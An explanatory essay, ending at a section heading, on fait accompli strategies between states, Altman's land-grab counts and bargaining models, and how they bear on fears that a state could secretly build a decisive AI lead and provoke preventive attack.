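# Fait accompli strategies and the danger of a secretly built AI lead

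## What is a fait accompli, and why does it matter for AI?

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a limited gain that one side takes without asking, in the hope that the loser will accept it rather than fight to reverse it. Political scientists use the term mainly for disputes between states, especially seizures of small pieces of territory. Some writers on artificial intelligence similarly fear that a state ahead in AI could finish an overwhelmingly powerful system in secret, and that its rivals would learn of it only when they could no longer do anything about it. This fear could matter even if no state carries out such a plan, because a rival that expects it has a reason to strike early.

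### Shooting, threatening and grabbing

Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, explains the idea using the example of an armed robber who wants someone's wallet. The robber can shoot the owner and take the wallet. He can point the gun and demand that the owner hand it over. Or he can grab the wallet and leave, betting that the owner won't start a fight with an armed man over some cash.

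Shooting the owner is *brute force*. The robber gets what he wants by defeating or disarming the owner, whose wishes then no longer matter. Demanding the wallet at gunpoint is *coercion*, because the robber obtains a concession by threatening harm. (Many scholars also count deterrence as coercion, but "coercion" below means only threats that demand a change, like the robber's, which are technically called compellence.) Grabbing the wallet is a *fait accompli*. The robber takes a limited gain without the owner's consent and hopes that the owner will relent rather than escalate.

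Scholars of strategy long paid little attention to the fait accompli. Colas (2022), in *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, starts from Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about brute force and coercion and whose work from the 1960s still frames American discussion of deterrence. According to Colas, Altman's research drew attention to small seizures of territory as something different from both. In *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, Jackson (2016) describes returning to the classic books on crises and bargaining after working as a strategist at the Pentagon, and finding only passing mentions of the fait accompli.

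The word "limited" in the definition is important. A man who loses his wallet still has his life, which gives him a good reason to let the robber go. Likewise, a state that loses an island still has its army and the rest of its territory, and it could lose much more in a war. If the taker tried to grab everything, the victim would have little left to protect by holding back.

Coercion and the fait accompli also differ in who chooses last. Under coercion, the victim still holds the thing in dispute when it decides whether to concede, and if it refuses, the coercer must decide whether to carry out the threat. After a fait accompli, the victim has already lost the thing and must choose between accepting the loss and escalating, so the victim would have to start any war. Jackson quotes an old description by the political scientist Oran Young, who called the fait accompli "the initiative that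 forces the opponent to initiate" or stand down. The strategy is attractive because the taker can make the gain without anyone believing a threat, but it is also risky because it leaves the victim to decide whether to go to war.

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is the standard example of a successful fait accompli. Russian troops took control of the peninsula, and Russia annexed it within weeks. According to Colas's figures, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with a single Ukrainian casualty. Ukraine did not go to war to get the peninsula back.

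Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands is the standard example of a fait accompli that failed. The military government landed troops there in April 1982, expecting Britain to protest and then negotiate. Britain instead sent a naval task force and retook the islands about ten weeks later, in a war that killed around 900 people.

Argentina misjudged how Britain would respond, and states make such mistakes fairly often. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of Altman's book *Taking Territory*, credits him with showing that miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945, and that the fait accompli became the main way for states to conquer land in that period.

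A fait accompli need not involve soldiers. Jackson's example is Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, in which President Nasser neither threatened anyone nor moved in small steps. (He too seems to have misjudged the response: Jackson thinks that he probably did not intend to trigger the Israeli invasion that followed.)

A fait accompli doesn't need surprise either, although surprise is common. China built its artificial islands in the South China Sea over years and in view of satellites, and its neighbours still had to choose between accepting the result and fighting over it. Schelling called the slow version "salami tactics", in which each slice is too thin to justify a war. An act is a fait accompli if the taker limits the gain and doesn't ask for consent, whether or not anyone saw it coming. The worry about AI also assumes secrecy, which the general idea doesn't require.

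### Why a state might fight before it has lost anything

A state that sees a grab coming could also act before it happens. Scholars of war distinguish two motives for doing so. A *pre-emptive attack* is one that a state makes because it believes the other side is about to attack, such as bombing enemy aircraft while they are fuelling for a raid. A *preventive attack*, such as bombing a half-built weapons plant, is one that a state makes because it expects the balance of power to be worse for it later, whether or not the other side currently plans to fight.

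Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), deliberately defines preventive attack loosely, to include cyberattacks and sabotage as well as missile strikes. *Preventive war* in the strict sense is narrower and means a war that a state starts because fighting now looks more promising than fighting later. Writers on AI don't always distinguish "preventive" from "preemptive". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) refers to a "preemptive attack" on an unfinished AI project, which is a preventive attack by the definitions above.

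Why would a state that fears the future fight rather than make a deal? The usual starting point is the bargaining view of war, which James Fearon set out in a 1995 article. War destroys things that both sides value, so whatever they expect a war to produce, there is usually a peaceful settlement that gives each side at least as much without the destruction.

In a made-up example, two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100 to each. A would win a war with a probability of 60%, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average, then, war is worth 50 to A (60 minus 10) and 30 to B (40 minus 10). Any split that leaves A with more than 50 and less than 70 is better for both than fighting.

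States still go to war partly because they disagree about the odds and each has an incentive to bluff. The reason that matters most for AI can apply even when both sides know everything. Suppose that A is growing and would win a war next year with a probability of 90%. That war would give A 80 and B nothing, so A could insist on a split that leaves B with at most 20. B can get 30 by fighting today. A would be willing to promise B 35 next year, because A would then keep 65, while a war today would give it only 50. Both sides would prefer that split to war today. But next year A will have no reason to keep its promise, and no court can enforce it, so B fights now.

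This is a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it after growing stronger. Nobody in the example is confused or malicious, and A may sincerely intend to keep its promise. The example makes the simplifying assumptions that a war today settles the matter for good and that only next year's division counts. Whether a real state would do better to fight depends on the size and speed of the shift in power.

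### The argument about AI

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why superintelligence might follow soon after AGI. AI systems that can do AI research could help build better systems, which would be better still at building their successors, and so on. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Opinions on the timing vary widely. In 2025, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s. In November 2026, Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

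The *leader* is the state that is ahead in AI, and the *laggard* is the rival that is behind. In nearly all of this literature they are the United States and China. The literature discusses states even though private companies build the American systems. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives several reasons for this, including that rivals may not distinguish between American companies and their government. Chinese military researchers who wrote about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, treated its abilities as an extension of American state power.

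The laggard fears a *decisive capability*, one that would let its holder impose its will on a rival that could no longer resist or retaliate effectively. (Much of the literature uses the term "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Patell and Guest use it more broadly, to mean the ability to get one's way through every form of power and to keep that position indefinitely.) Mueller lists the forms that enthusiasts for AGI have suggested: military and cyber power that other states can't protect themselves against, a defence that makes its owner invulnerable to nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics. Between nuclear powers the test is fairly clear, because a capability isn't decisive if the laggard can still destroy the leader's cities in retaliation.

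The worry is then a chain of four claims:

1. The leader could build a decisive capability without the laggard seeing it in time.
2. On the day the leader revealed it, the laggard could no longer respond.
3. The laggard can foresee this.
4. The laggard is therefore tempted to act early, while acting still has some hope of success.

Each of these can be false while the others are true, and the sections that follow test them one by one.

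The stolen wallet analogy only partly fits. The victim of a theft can still chase the robber, who is counting on him not to bother. A laggard could not respond after a rival gained a truly decisive capability. Its last real chance to act comes before the project is finished, which is why the argument ends in a preventive attack rather than a decision about whether to retaliate.

Katzke and Futerman come closest to stating the whole argument. They assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be decisive, as people who want the United States to race for it believe, and ask what else would follow. They argue that a decisive advantage would have to arrive very quickly, because a slow rise would give other states time to catch up or interfere. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. A rival that accepted both points would see the project as a threat to its existence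 and might risk a limited war to stop it. The rival would have to act before the project was finished, because a decisive capability would leave it unable to deter the leader afterwards. One way the advantage could arrive so quickly is through automated AI research, which could rapidly widen one side's small initial lead, according to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

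Katzke and Futerman's view of secrecy is nearly the opposite of the first claim. They think a project of this size would probably be noticed through its energy use, its infrastructure and supply chains, and the movements of its researchers. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) predicts, more modestly, that states would *try* to hide any breakthrough that gave them a strategic advantage. Katzke and Futerman also see a successful secret as one of the few ways to avoid a war, because nobody attacks a project they don't know about. The chain above instead concerns a laggard that knows roughly what the leader is attempting but doubts that it would notice the last stage, and so may feel it has to act on weak evidence.

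The obvious remedy, a promise by the leader not to use the capability to destroy or subjugate anyone, would be hard to make credible. Patell and Guest call this severe form of the commitment problem the power shift problem. The United States' behavior today, while other states can still constrain it, may be a poor guide to how it would behave once they couldn't. It would also be hard to back the promise with something valuable, because a sum of money that would hurt to forfeit now might be trivial after AI had multiplied the size of the economy.

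There is serious doubt that a decisive capability is possible. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, and Patell and Guest call the feared capabilities speculative. If they are right, the second claim is false. The laggard's leaders could still believe it, however, and Mueller stresses that decisions to attack depend on beliefs. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons has the same motive to attack as one that is right.

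Sources differ on whether a laggard with such beliefs would act. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* treats a nation on the verge of superintelligence as a national security emergency for its rivals, who might threaten sabotage rather than give up power. Rendall and colleagues are less sure. They note that states have gone to war because they feared a rival's decisive advantage, but that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to picture a state attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless work in data centres. They add that the risk of an attack would rise if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. Mueller suggests that China's leaders may not want to stop American progress. They could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what research they can, and count on putting it to use faster.

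## How often do states gain ground by fait accompli rather than by threats?

Since the First World War, states have gained territory by fait accompli about nine times as often as by threats. Altman's 2017 article, *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, counts 105 land grabs between 1918 and 2015, and only 12 cases in which a threat made a state give up land. His doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), had already reached the same general conclusion. Much of the case for treating the fait accompli as ordinary state behaviour depends on this count and the definitions behind it.

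### What Altman counted

A *land grab* is a military deployment that seizes disputed territory with the intention of keeping it. A raid is not a land grab, because the raiders intend to leave. In a *coerced cession*, a state hands over territory because another state has threatened force.

Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, gives a real example of each of the robber's three options. Germany acquired the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, by coercion in 1938. Russia took Crimea by fait accompli in 2014. Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait counts as brute force because Iraq tried to conquer the entire country.

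Altman left out conquests of whole states, since those are not limited gains, so Iraq's conquest of Kuwait is not among the 105 cases. He also left out territory that changed hands while new states were forming, as when an empire breaks up, and seizures that nobody contested. The remaining cases are roughly those in which a challenger could have used either a threat or a fait accompli. A state that wants its neighbour's valley can demand it or take it, but if it wants an island that nobody else claims, there is no one to demand it from.

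Altman compiled the list of land grabs himself, although political scientists already kept catalogues of territorial changes, militarised disputes and territorial claims. He cites all of these in a follow-up article, *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), where he argues that attempts to conquer parts of states were far more common after 1945 than earlier researchers had recognised.

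### What he found

These are the 2017 counts. The figures for the years before 1945 come from subtracting the later cases from the totals.

| | Land grabs | Coerced cessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 to 1945 | 30 | 11 |
| 1945 to 2015 | 75 | 1 |
| Whole period | 105 | 12 |
| Held without a break for ten years | 42 | 4 |

The yearly number of land grabs barely changed, at about one a year (30 in 27 years, then 75 in 70 years), but coerced cessions almost disappeared. Because the number of states roughly tripled after 1945, any one state was less likely to suffer a land grab.

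Gains of land by threat were never common. Nine of the twelve fall between 1937 and 1940, which leaves three for the other nine decades. In those four years, Germany obtained the Sudetenland and then Memel, a Lithuanian port, by threats, and a Soviet ultimatum made Romania give up Bessarabia. Great powers have had small neighbours throughout the period, but outside those four years they hardly ever gained land this way. This counts against reading the cases as evidence that demands for land work when a great power makes them of a small neighbour that nobody will defend.

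Of the 105 land grabs, 28 were retaliation for a grab by the other side. Altman describes how this might happen in the Senkakus, a group of uninhabited islands that Japan controls and China claims. If China seized only the largest island, Japan could occupy the smaller ones instead of attacking the Chinese troops or merely protesting their presence.

The remaining 77 grabs were initial ones, and 28 of those (36%) led to war. (The number is the same as for the retaliatory grabs by coincidence.) That is a high rate for a strategy meant to gain something without a war. The rate varies a great deal with the target. Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, and only the Falklands seizure led to war. No third party fired a shot to defend the victim in any of them. If islands account for only one of the 28 wars, initial grabs of other land led to war about half the time, though this rough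 estimate combines two slightly different counts.

The 36% also reflects which targets states choose, and they tend to choose ones that look safe. In his thesis, Altman found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted what he calls a geographical grey area, either an island lying awkwardly between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. It was easier to gain land in such places without provoking a war. Trying to seize territory that clearly belonged to another state would presumably have been more dangerous than the average suggests.

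Nuclear weapons have not prevented fighting over such places. Altman notes that nuclear powers had fought each other twice by 2018, both times over a small piece of ground. The Soviet Union and China clashed over Zhenbao, a river island, in 1969. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 after Pakistani forces covertly occupied mountain positions near Kargil, in Kashmir.

Gains made by fait accompli often don't last. The taker still held the land at the end of the dispute in 52 of the 105 cases, and in 42 it kept the land without a break for ten years. Coerced cessions did no better, with only four of the twelve lasting ten years. Most of these cessions came just before a world war that redrew the same borders, so their record may be a poor guide to how long coerced cessions last in calmer times.

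### The later article and the book

Altman's 2017 article was about how states gain territory, and his 2020 article addresses a larger dispute over why conquest became less common after 1945. The usual explanation was a *territorial integrity norm*, a shared rule that states should not change borders by force. Scholars who held this view thought conquest had fallen sharply after 1945 and nearly ended after 1975.

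Altman agrees that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but he found that attempts to seize parts of states continued. Before 1945, a challenger often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Later challengers more often seized a small region first and then tried to avoid a war. They increasingly picked places with few inhabitants and no garrison, and these small seizures have not declined. Altman concludes that states have become reluctant to commit aggression likely to cause a war, but not especially reluctant to move borders. In his view, the decline of war changed conquest, rather than the other way round.

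The Economist used Altman's data to report that violent attempts to take territory had fallen from roughly one a year to almost none. This fits his account quite well. If states increasingly choose empty and undefended places, seizures can continue while violent ones become rare.

Altman (2026), in *Taking Territory*, extends the data to 2024 and counts 175 conquest attempts. This total isn't comparable with the earlier 105, because it includes attempts whether or not they succeeded and covers large conquests as well as small seizures. It also excludes land that a state handed over under threat, so it can't be used to calculate a new ratio. There does not seem to be a more recent count of coerced cessions, so nine to one is still the latest figure. A few new cessions since 2015 would hardly change it.

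The book is also about motives, which the 2017 count doesn't cover. Altman and Lee (2022) had already argued in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* that the value of the land usually can't explain why states take such small pieces, and that states often take them "to be seen seizing it".

### Does the count show that taking works better than demanding?

Altman's count doesn't directly show how often threats work, because it includes threats that succeeded and leaves out those that failed. The 12 successes are compatible with very different success rates. To use hypothetical numbers, if states had made only 24 serious demands for land in the whole period, the rate would be 50%, about the same as the share of land grabs that the taker still held at the end of the dispute. If they had made 240 demands, the rate would be 5%.

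A government deciding whether to demand territory or seize it needs to know how often each approach succeeds and the risk of war each carries. But a simple count of gains by each method can still be informative when the worry is what a rival might do next, as it is with a secret AI project, because the count shows how states have in fact lost territory.

The comparison also favours land grabs because it counts a cession only if the threat worked, but counts a grab even if the taker soon lost the land. Counting only grabs the taker still held when the dispute ended gives 52 grabs against 12 cessions, or about four to one. This is probably too harsh on grabs, since some of the twelve cessions didn't last either. Counting only gains that lasted ten years gives 42 against 4, or about ten to one. Dropping retaliatory grabs, on the grounds that the first grab provoked them, gives 77 against 12.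 Grabs come out well ahead in every version, but "nine to one" is more precise than the data support.

A bigger problem is that the count ignores size, so a rock counts as much as a province. The Sudetenland, ceded under threat, had about three million inhabitants, while many of the seizures involved islands or mountainsides where almost nobody lived. A count weighted by population would favour the fait accompli much less, at least before 1945. After 1945, weighting would be unlikely to change the conclusion, because only one cession can be set against Crimea and all the other seizures.

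Some threats also go unrecorded. A government may make a threat in private, and a powerful state may not need to make one at all if its neighbour can guess what would follow a refusal. The neighbour then gives way in what looks like an ordinary negotiation. In 2024, for example, Armenia agreed through a joint border commission to hand four abandoned border villages to Azerbaijan, after its prime minister had warned residents that refusing could mean war. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether this was a coerced cession or a border settlement. The most effective threats may be the hardest to detect, so a list of coerced cessions could omit them.

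This objection is right in principle, but researchers would have had to overlook 74 coerced cessions since 1945 for the two totals to be equal. Land is hard to transfer quietly, because maps and treaties change and people find themselves living in another country. A researcher might misread the reason for a transfer, but would probably not miss the transfer itself. The objection is much stronger for concessions that leave no such trace, like a dropped alliance or an abandoned weapons programme.

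Altman responds to the emphasis on coercion by asking, for any disputed area, how each side came to hold its current positions and how well purely verbal demands have worked. He cites the South China Sea as a warning. In January 2017 Rex Tillerson, then the nominee for US Secretary of State, told a Senate hearing that China's island-building would have to stop and that the United States would deny China access to the islands, but China kept them. Altman suggests asking which side has the better unilateral move, as well as which side is more determined.

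Altman doesn't claim that threats are useless. Credible threats help a state keep land it has seized, because the victim holds back partly out of fear of what a counterattack would bring. Many successful grabs therefore depend on a threat that follows the seizure. Deterrent threats also influence which land gets taken. In his thesis, Altman describes a crisis as a contest in which one side draws red lines and the other looks for gaps in them, so that it can advance without openly attacking. If clear red lines often held, we would expect grabs to be concentrated in grey areas, as they are. A count of gains also leaves out land that nobody tried to take because a threat protected it.

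It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond territory. An army can occupy an island without its owner's help, but a trade agreement, a change of policy or a right to inspect factories requires the other side to act. States that want such things have to bargain or threaten, so a count of all concessions might well show that coercion is more common than the fait accompli. Altman calls the territorial data a starting point for measuring how common the fait accompli is. In his thesis, he also examines two crises that were not simple land grabs, the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and finds the same search for ways to advance without firing. Two well-chosen cases show that the logic can apply beyond territory, but not how often it does. For a capability that a state builds at home, the relevant question is whether the state needs its rival's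 cooperation, as it would for a treaty, or can go ahead without it.

### When planners use the term for invasions

Altman's numbers cover limited gains, but American defence planners often use "fait accompli" for something much larger. Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, objects that the scenarios behind much US planning are really invasions. In one, Russia occupies Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania before NATO can respond, and in another, China conquers Taiwan before American forces arrive. Planners call these faits accomplis against the United States, on the theory that Washington would find the matter settled and decide not to fight.

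Kofman thinks this is a confusion. A fait accompli is a bet that the other side won't fight, and the Baltic states and Taiwan surely would, so an attacker trying to win before help arrived would still be trying to win a war. He also thinks planners misunderstand what drives a fait accompli. They infer an enemy's plans from its missiles and air defences, and conclude that a shift in the military balance would tempt it to strike. In the historical cases, he argues, the decision to seize territory depended more on how much the attacker valued it and whether the attacker thought the other side cared enough to fight. Pakistan, for example, moved against India at Kargil although India was the stronger power.

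Kofman writes that real faits accomplis mostly arise in long-running disputes over poorly defined borders, small islands and thinly populated mountains. Crimea is an outlier because of its size. If Russia tried this against NATO, he would expect it to take a small, low-value border area, or perhaps islands such as Svalbard, a demilitarised Norwegian archipelago. Altman similarly adds the seizure of one of Taiwan's outlying islands, such as Kinmen or Itu Aba, to the usual scenarios of invasion, blockade and bombing.

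Russia launched a large-scale invasion of Ukraine less than two years after Kofman wrote. The invasion did not refute him, because his article allows for large wars and his examples were states inside NATO or close to the United States. But it makes the rarity of large conquests since 1945 less reassuring than it seemed in 2020. It also supports his distinction, since Ukraine had not gone to war over Crimea but fought with full force when Russia sent columns towards Kyiv in 2022. By Altman's definition, the 2022 invasion was an attempt at brute force, and the record of successful land grabs was a poor guide to its outcome.

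Kofman thinks great powers do use faits accomplis against each other, though generally to improve their strategic position rather than to gain land. His only two examples are the Soviet missiles in Cuba and the Russian troops who occupied Pristina airport in Kosovo in 1999, before the NATO-led peacekeeping force got there. He says the side that tries this is often the militarily weaker one, and that the result can be a nuclear crisis. Neither he nor Altman offers a count of such moves comparable to the one for territory.

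How governments define a fait accompli affects how they try to deter one. Altman warns that a state can credibly deter an invasion and still fail to deter a small grab, because the victim's threat to fight is less believable when little is at stake. He often prefers a *tripwire*, a force too small to win but placed so that the taker would have to attack it, like the Western garrisons in Cold War Berlin. Kofman's example is Sweden, which stationed a small force on the island of Gotland. Planners who think of a fait accompli as a rapid invasion tend to ask for forces large enough to defeat one. Kofman expects those forces to add little against an opponent who is betting that nobody will fight.

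## Why would a state take rather than demand, and hide its preparations?

Altman's counts show that states gain land mostly by taking it, but they don't show why. In his 2017 article, he offers four explanations and leaves open which is right.

One reason to take rather than demand is that threats to fight are hard to believe. A government that demands an island has to persuade the owner that it would fight for the island, but a bluffing government would say the same thing. Landing troops avoids this problem because the government doesn't need anyone to believe it beforehand.

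A state that has taken something may still not believe the other side will use force, even after an explicit threat. In *既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交*, a Japanese study of threats made in response to faits accomplis, Onishi (2023) found ten cases between 1946 and 2001 in which a state threatened force to make another state undo a fait accompli. Only the American threat in the Cuban missile crisis worked. The other nine cases all ended in fighting, although in about half of them the taker had thought the other side would not use force. Nasser thought the British and French ultimatum over Suez was a bluff, and Argentina had made no plans to defend the Falklands against a British attempt to retake them.

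These takers had already bet on a weak response, so they were probably harder to convince than most governments. The same data include 104 military threats since 1945, covering demands of every kind. About a third succeeded, so threats are often disbelieved but still work fairly often.

Altman's second explanation is the value of surprise. If a state demands an island first, the owner learns which one to garrison. This explanation fits Pakistan's covert move at Kargil, but not China's open island-building.

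The third reason is that asking first suggests weakness. The owner may reason that a rival able and willing to take the island would have done so already, and that one who asks must have doubts. If determined states know this and stop asking, the inference becomes more accurate, because most of those still asking are unsure.

The fourth is that the owner loses little by making the challenger prove it is willing to use force. If the challenger was bluffing, the owner keeps the island. If the challenger lands troops, the owner can still give up the island and end up about where it would have been had it conceded. Conceding may also damage the owner's reputation. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) argues that powerful challengers tend to underestimate this damage and so fail to make up for it with smaller demands or side payments. It illustrates the argument with the 1939 Soviet-Finnish crisis.

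Refusing a demand carries little risk, however, only if the challenger would then take the island and stop there. Czechoslovakia in 1938 and Romania in 1940 had to fear a much larger war if they refused, which may help explain why the rare successful demands for land cluster in those years. More than one of the four explanations could apply in the same crisis, and telling them apart would require evidence about what each government believed when it decided, not just a list of who gained what.

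### Tarar's model of taking and bargaining

In 2016, the political scientist Ahmer Tarar published a formal model of the choice between taking and demanding. *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Hastey 2020) describes it as a game between a satisfied state, which holds a divisible good such as territory, and a dissatisfied state, which wants part of it. The dissatisfied state can negotiate or seize a portion. After a seizure, the satisfied state can accept the loss or fight to reverse it. It may also attack first if it expects a seizure. The military balance stays the same throughout.

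A seizure is wasteful because it uses resources and might start a war. In principle, both states could avoid this waste if the satisfied state handed over roughly what its rival was able to take. Tarar identifies two reasons why this may not happen.

One reason to take rather than demand is that the defender can't tell whether the challenger is willing to act. Many states complain about a border but few would act, so the defender may do best by offering little or nothing. A determined challenger then takes more than the defender would have offered.

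A state may also take rather than demand because moving first gives it an advantage. Talks give the defender time to reinforce, and the challenger doesn't trust it not to. Jackson, summarising the article for War on the Rocks, therefore describes the fait accompli as the result of a commitment problem. The distrust is reasonable, since the defender could use the time to place a tripwire. In slides published by NSI (2018), an American research company, Altman warns that placing a tripwire can itself be a provocation.

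This is the same kind of commitment problem as the one between states A and B earlier, but here the defender is the side that would grow stronger by waiting. Powell (2006) argued that preventive wars and attacks driven by a first-strike advantage share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that a state that doesn't strike first lets the advantage pass to its opponent, as if the balance of power had suddenly shifted.

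Tarar's article contains no empirical test, as Onishi points out. It shows that sensible governments could end up with a fait accompli, but not how often they do so for these reasons. Hastey adds shifting power to the model and finds that any shift towards a dissatisfied state can lead to grabs if the losses from taking are small enough. He then compares two of China's disputes. China has repeatedly seized positions in the South China Sea, where its rivals are mostly weaker neighbours, but has held back in the East China Sea, where it faces Japan and its ally, the United States. The comparison fits the model, but two disputes involving the same country are weak evidence for it.

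### How large a grab is safe?

A state planning to take something has to judge whether the defender will fight to get it back. Suppose, as an illustration not drawn from these studies, that a challenger seizes something worth *x* to the defender. If the defender fights, it has probability *p* of recovering what was taken, but it loses *c* in the fighting whether or not it wins. It therefore fights only if *p* times *x* is greater than *c*.

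If *p* is 0.6 and *c* is 6, the defender will fight for anything worth more than 10, so the largest safe grab is 10. Fearon's 1995 article similarly finds that if both sides know each other's strength and resolve, the challenger takes just less than the defender would fight for, and the defender accepts the loss.

Now suppose surprise lets the challenger dig in before the defender can react, which cuts *p* to 0.3. The largest safe grab rises to 20. If the challenger loses 2 in carrying out the seizure, its net gain is 18. A peaceful transfer of 19 would be better for both, since the challenger would gain 19 rather than 18 and the defender would lose 19 rather than 20. But once talks begin, the defender can reinforce and bring *p* back up to 0.6, and then it has no reason to concede more than 10. The challenger foresees this, so it seizes the 20 instead of negotiating.

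The challenger may also misjudge the defender. Suppose that *p* is 0.6 again, but *c* could be either 3 or 9, and only the defender knows which. A defender with a cost of 3 fights for anything above 5, and one with a cost of 9 fights for anything above 15. If the challenger takes 12, trying to recover it is worth 7.2 (0.6 times 12), so a defender with a cost of 3 goes to war and one with a cost of 9 accepts the loss. The defender can't convince the challenger by announcing that its cost is 3, because it would say so even if its cost were 9.

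The challenger could safely take 5. But suppose it thinks the two costs are equally likely, and that a war would cost it 6 as well. If it grabs 12, half the time it gets 12. The other half it gets a war worth −1.2, because it has a 0.4 probability of keeping the 12 and loses 6 by fighting. The average is 5.4, slightly better than the safe grab, and a grab of 15 would average 7.5. A challenger that reasons correctly may therefore choose a grab that has a 50% chance of starting a war.

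The largest safe grab is *c* divided by *p*. A grab can succeed because it is too small to be worth a fight, or because fighting is unlikely to undo it. If *p* fell to 0.05 while *c* stayed at 6, the limit would be 120. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) describes how takers can lower *p* by making physical changes, such as fortifications, that nobody can remove without a military confrontation.

Surprise helps in this way only if its effects last. In the Falklands they didn't, because Britain still had time to assemble a task force.

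The formula is least reliable for very large grabs, because it treats *c* as fixed. In practice *c* falls as the loss grows, since the victim has less left to protect. If *c* were 1 rather than 6, a victim with a *p* of 0.05 would fight over anything worth more than 20. Most successful land grabs have been small, whereas the worry about AI is a very large loss that the victim can no longer undo.

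### Why hide strength that could win concessions?

A strong state may hide its strength, even though showing it might frighten an opponent into conceding more. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) begins with China's intervention in the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces under American command were advancing through North Korea, and China wanted to stop them from unifying the country. In late November, American commanders estimated that they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", against more than 440,000 troops of their own. But China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They marched over mountain roads and hid by day, and officers had permission to shoot anyone who moved when aircraft appeared. General MacArthur launched his final offensive on 24 November, and a Chinese counterattack shattered it.

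Schelling had found China's secrecy hard to explain, because a hidden army couldn't deter anyone and a visible one might have stopped the advance without a battle. Slantchev argues that China had to prepare for deterrence to fail. American air power could have destroyed an exposed army before it fought, and Washington might have committed more forces if it had known about the army. A strong state in a crisis wants its opponent to believe it is strong while they bargain, but to underestimate it if they fight.

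Some scholars think China's warnings before it entered the Korean War were credible and Washington was wrong to dismiss them. Others think China wanted the war. Slantchev rejects both views. If China did want the war, the advantage of surprise would be enough to explain why it hid its preparations.

In his model, a challenger who may be weak or strong demands a share of a prize. If the opponent rejects the demand, war follows, and she decides whether to mobilise further before fighting. Extra mobilisation is worthwhile only against a strong challenger. A weak challenger makes a modest demand. A strong one sometimes makes a large demand, which is a believable sign of strength because it carries a higher risk of war against an opponent who has armed. At other times it makes the same modest demand as a weak challenger, so a modest demand does not necessarily mean the challenger is weak. By hiding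 its strength, the strong challenger gets worse terms if the opponent accepts, but fights an unprepared opponent if she refuses.

One surprising result is that a strong challenger pretends to be weak less often when it would gain more from catching its opponent unprepared. The opponent also knows how badly an ambush would hurt it, so it arms as a precaution.

In Slantchev's model, a strong challenger feigns weakness less often when an ambush would be more dangerous. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the prize is worth 100 and extra mobilisation costs the opponent 15. If mobilising lowers a weak challenger's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and a strong one's by 25, the opponent mobilises when she thinks the challenger is more than 50% likely to be strong. If an ambush is more dangerous, so that mobilising lowers the strong challenger's chance by 45 points, she mobilises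 at anything above 25%. Suppose also that before hearing any demand she thinks the challenger is 60% likely to be strong. A strong challenger then feigns weakness about 67% of the time in the first case, but only about 22% in the second.

This protection depends on the opponent knowing how much she could lose. A government that thinks surprise could do it little harm has no reason to take precautions, and is easier to deceive. MacArthur, for example, had assured President Truman that a Chinese intervention would end in "the greatest slaughter" of the Chinese.

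In Slantchev's model, the challenger's strength is secret from the start. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, show that states may create such secrets even when they have none at first. In their models, two states choose how much to invest in military capacity, then bargain, and go to war if bargaining fails. Across a large class of these models, each side has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact capacity, even though this creates a risk of war. If a rival were certain that a state would arm heavily, it would make concessions on that assumption, so the state could secretly save the money and still get the concessions. Once the rival realised this, it could no longer be certain that the state would arm.

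Whether a state gains from secrecy can also depend on how many rivals it has. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a state with two rivals, one that would attack if the state looked weak and another that would attack if the state seemed to be building up its strength. Under some conditions, the state does best to leave both unsure of its military strength.

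Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, doubts that states hide their strength mainly because they have no convincing way to reveal it. Leaders and soldiers have found many easy ways to prove what their forces could do, yet strong and weak states alike have kept such information to themselves. This suggests that they worry more about how a rival would use the information than about whether the rival would believe it.

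### When secrecy pays

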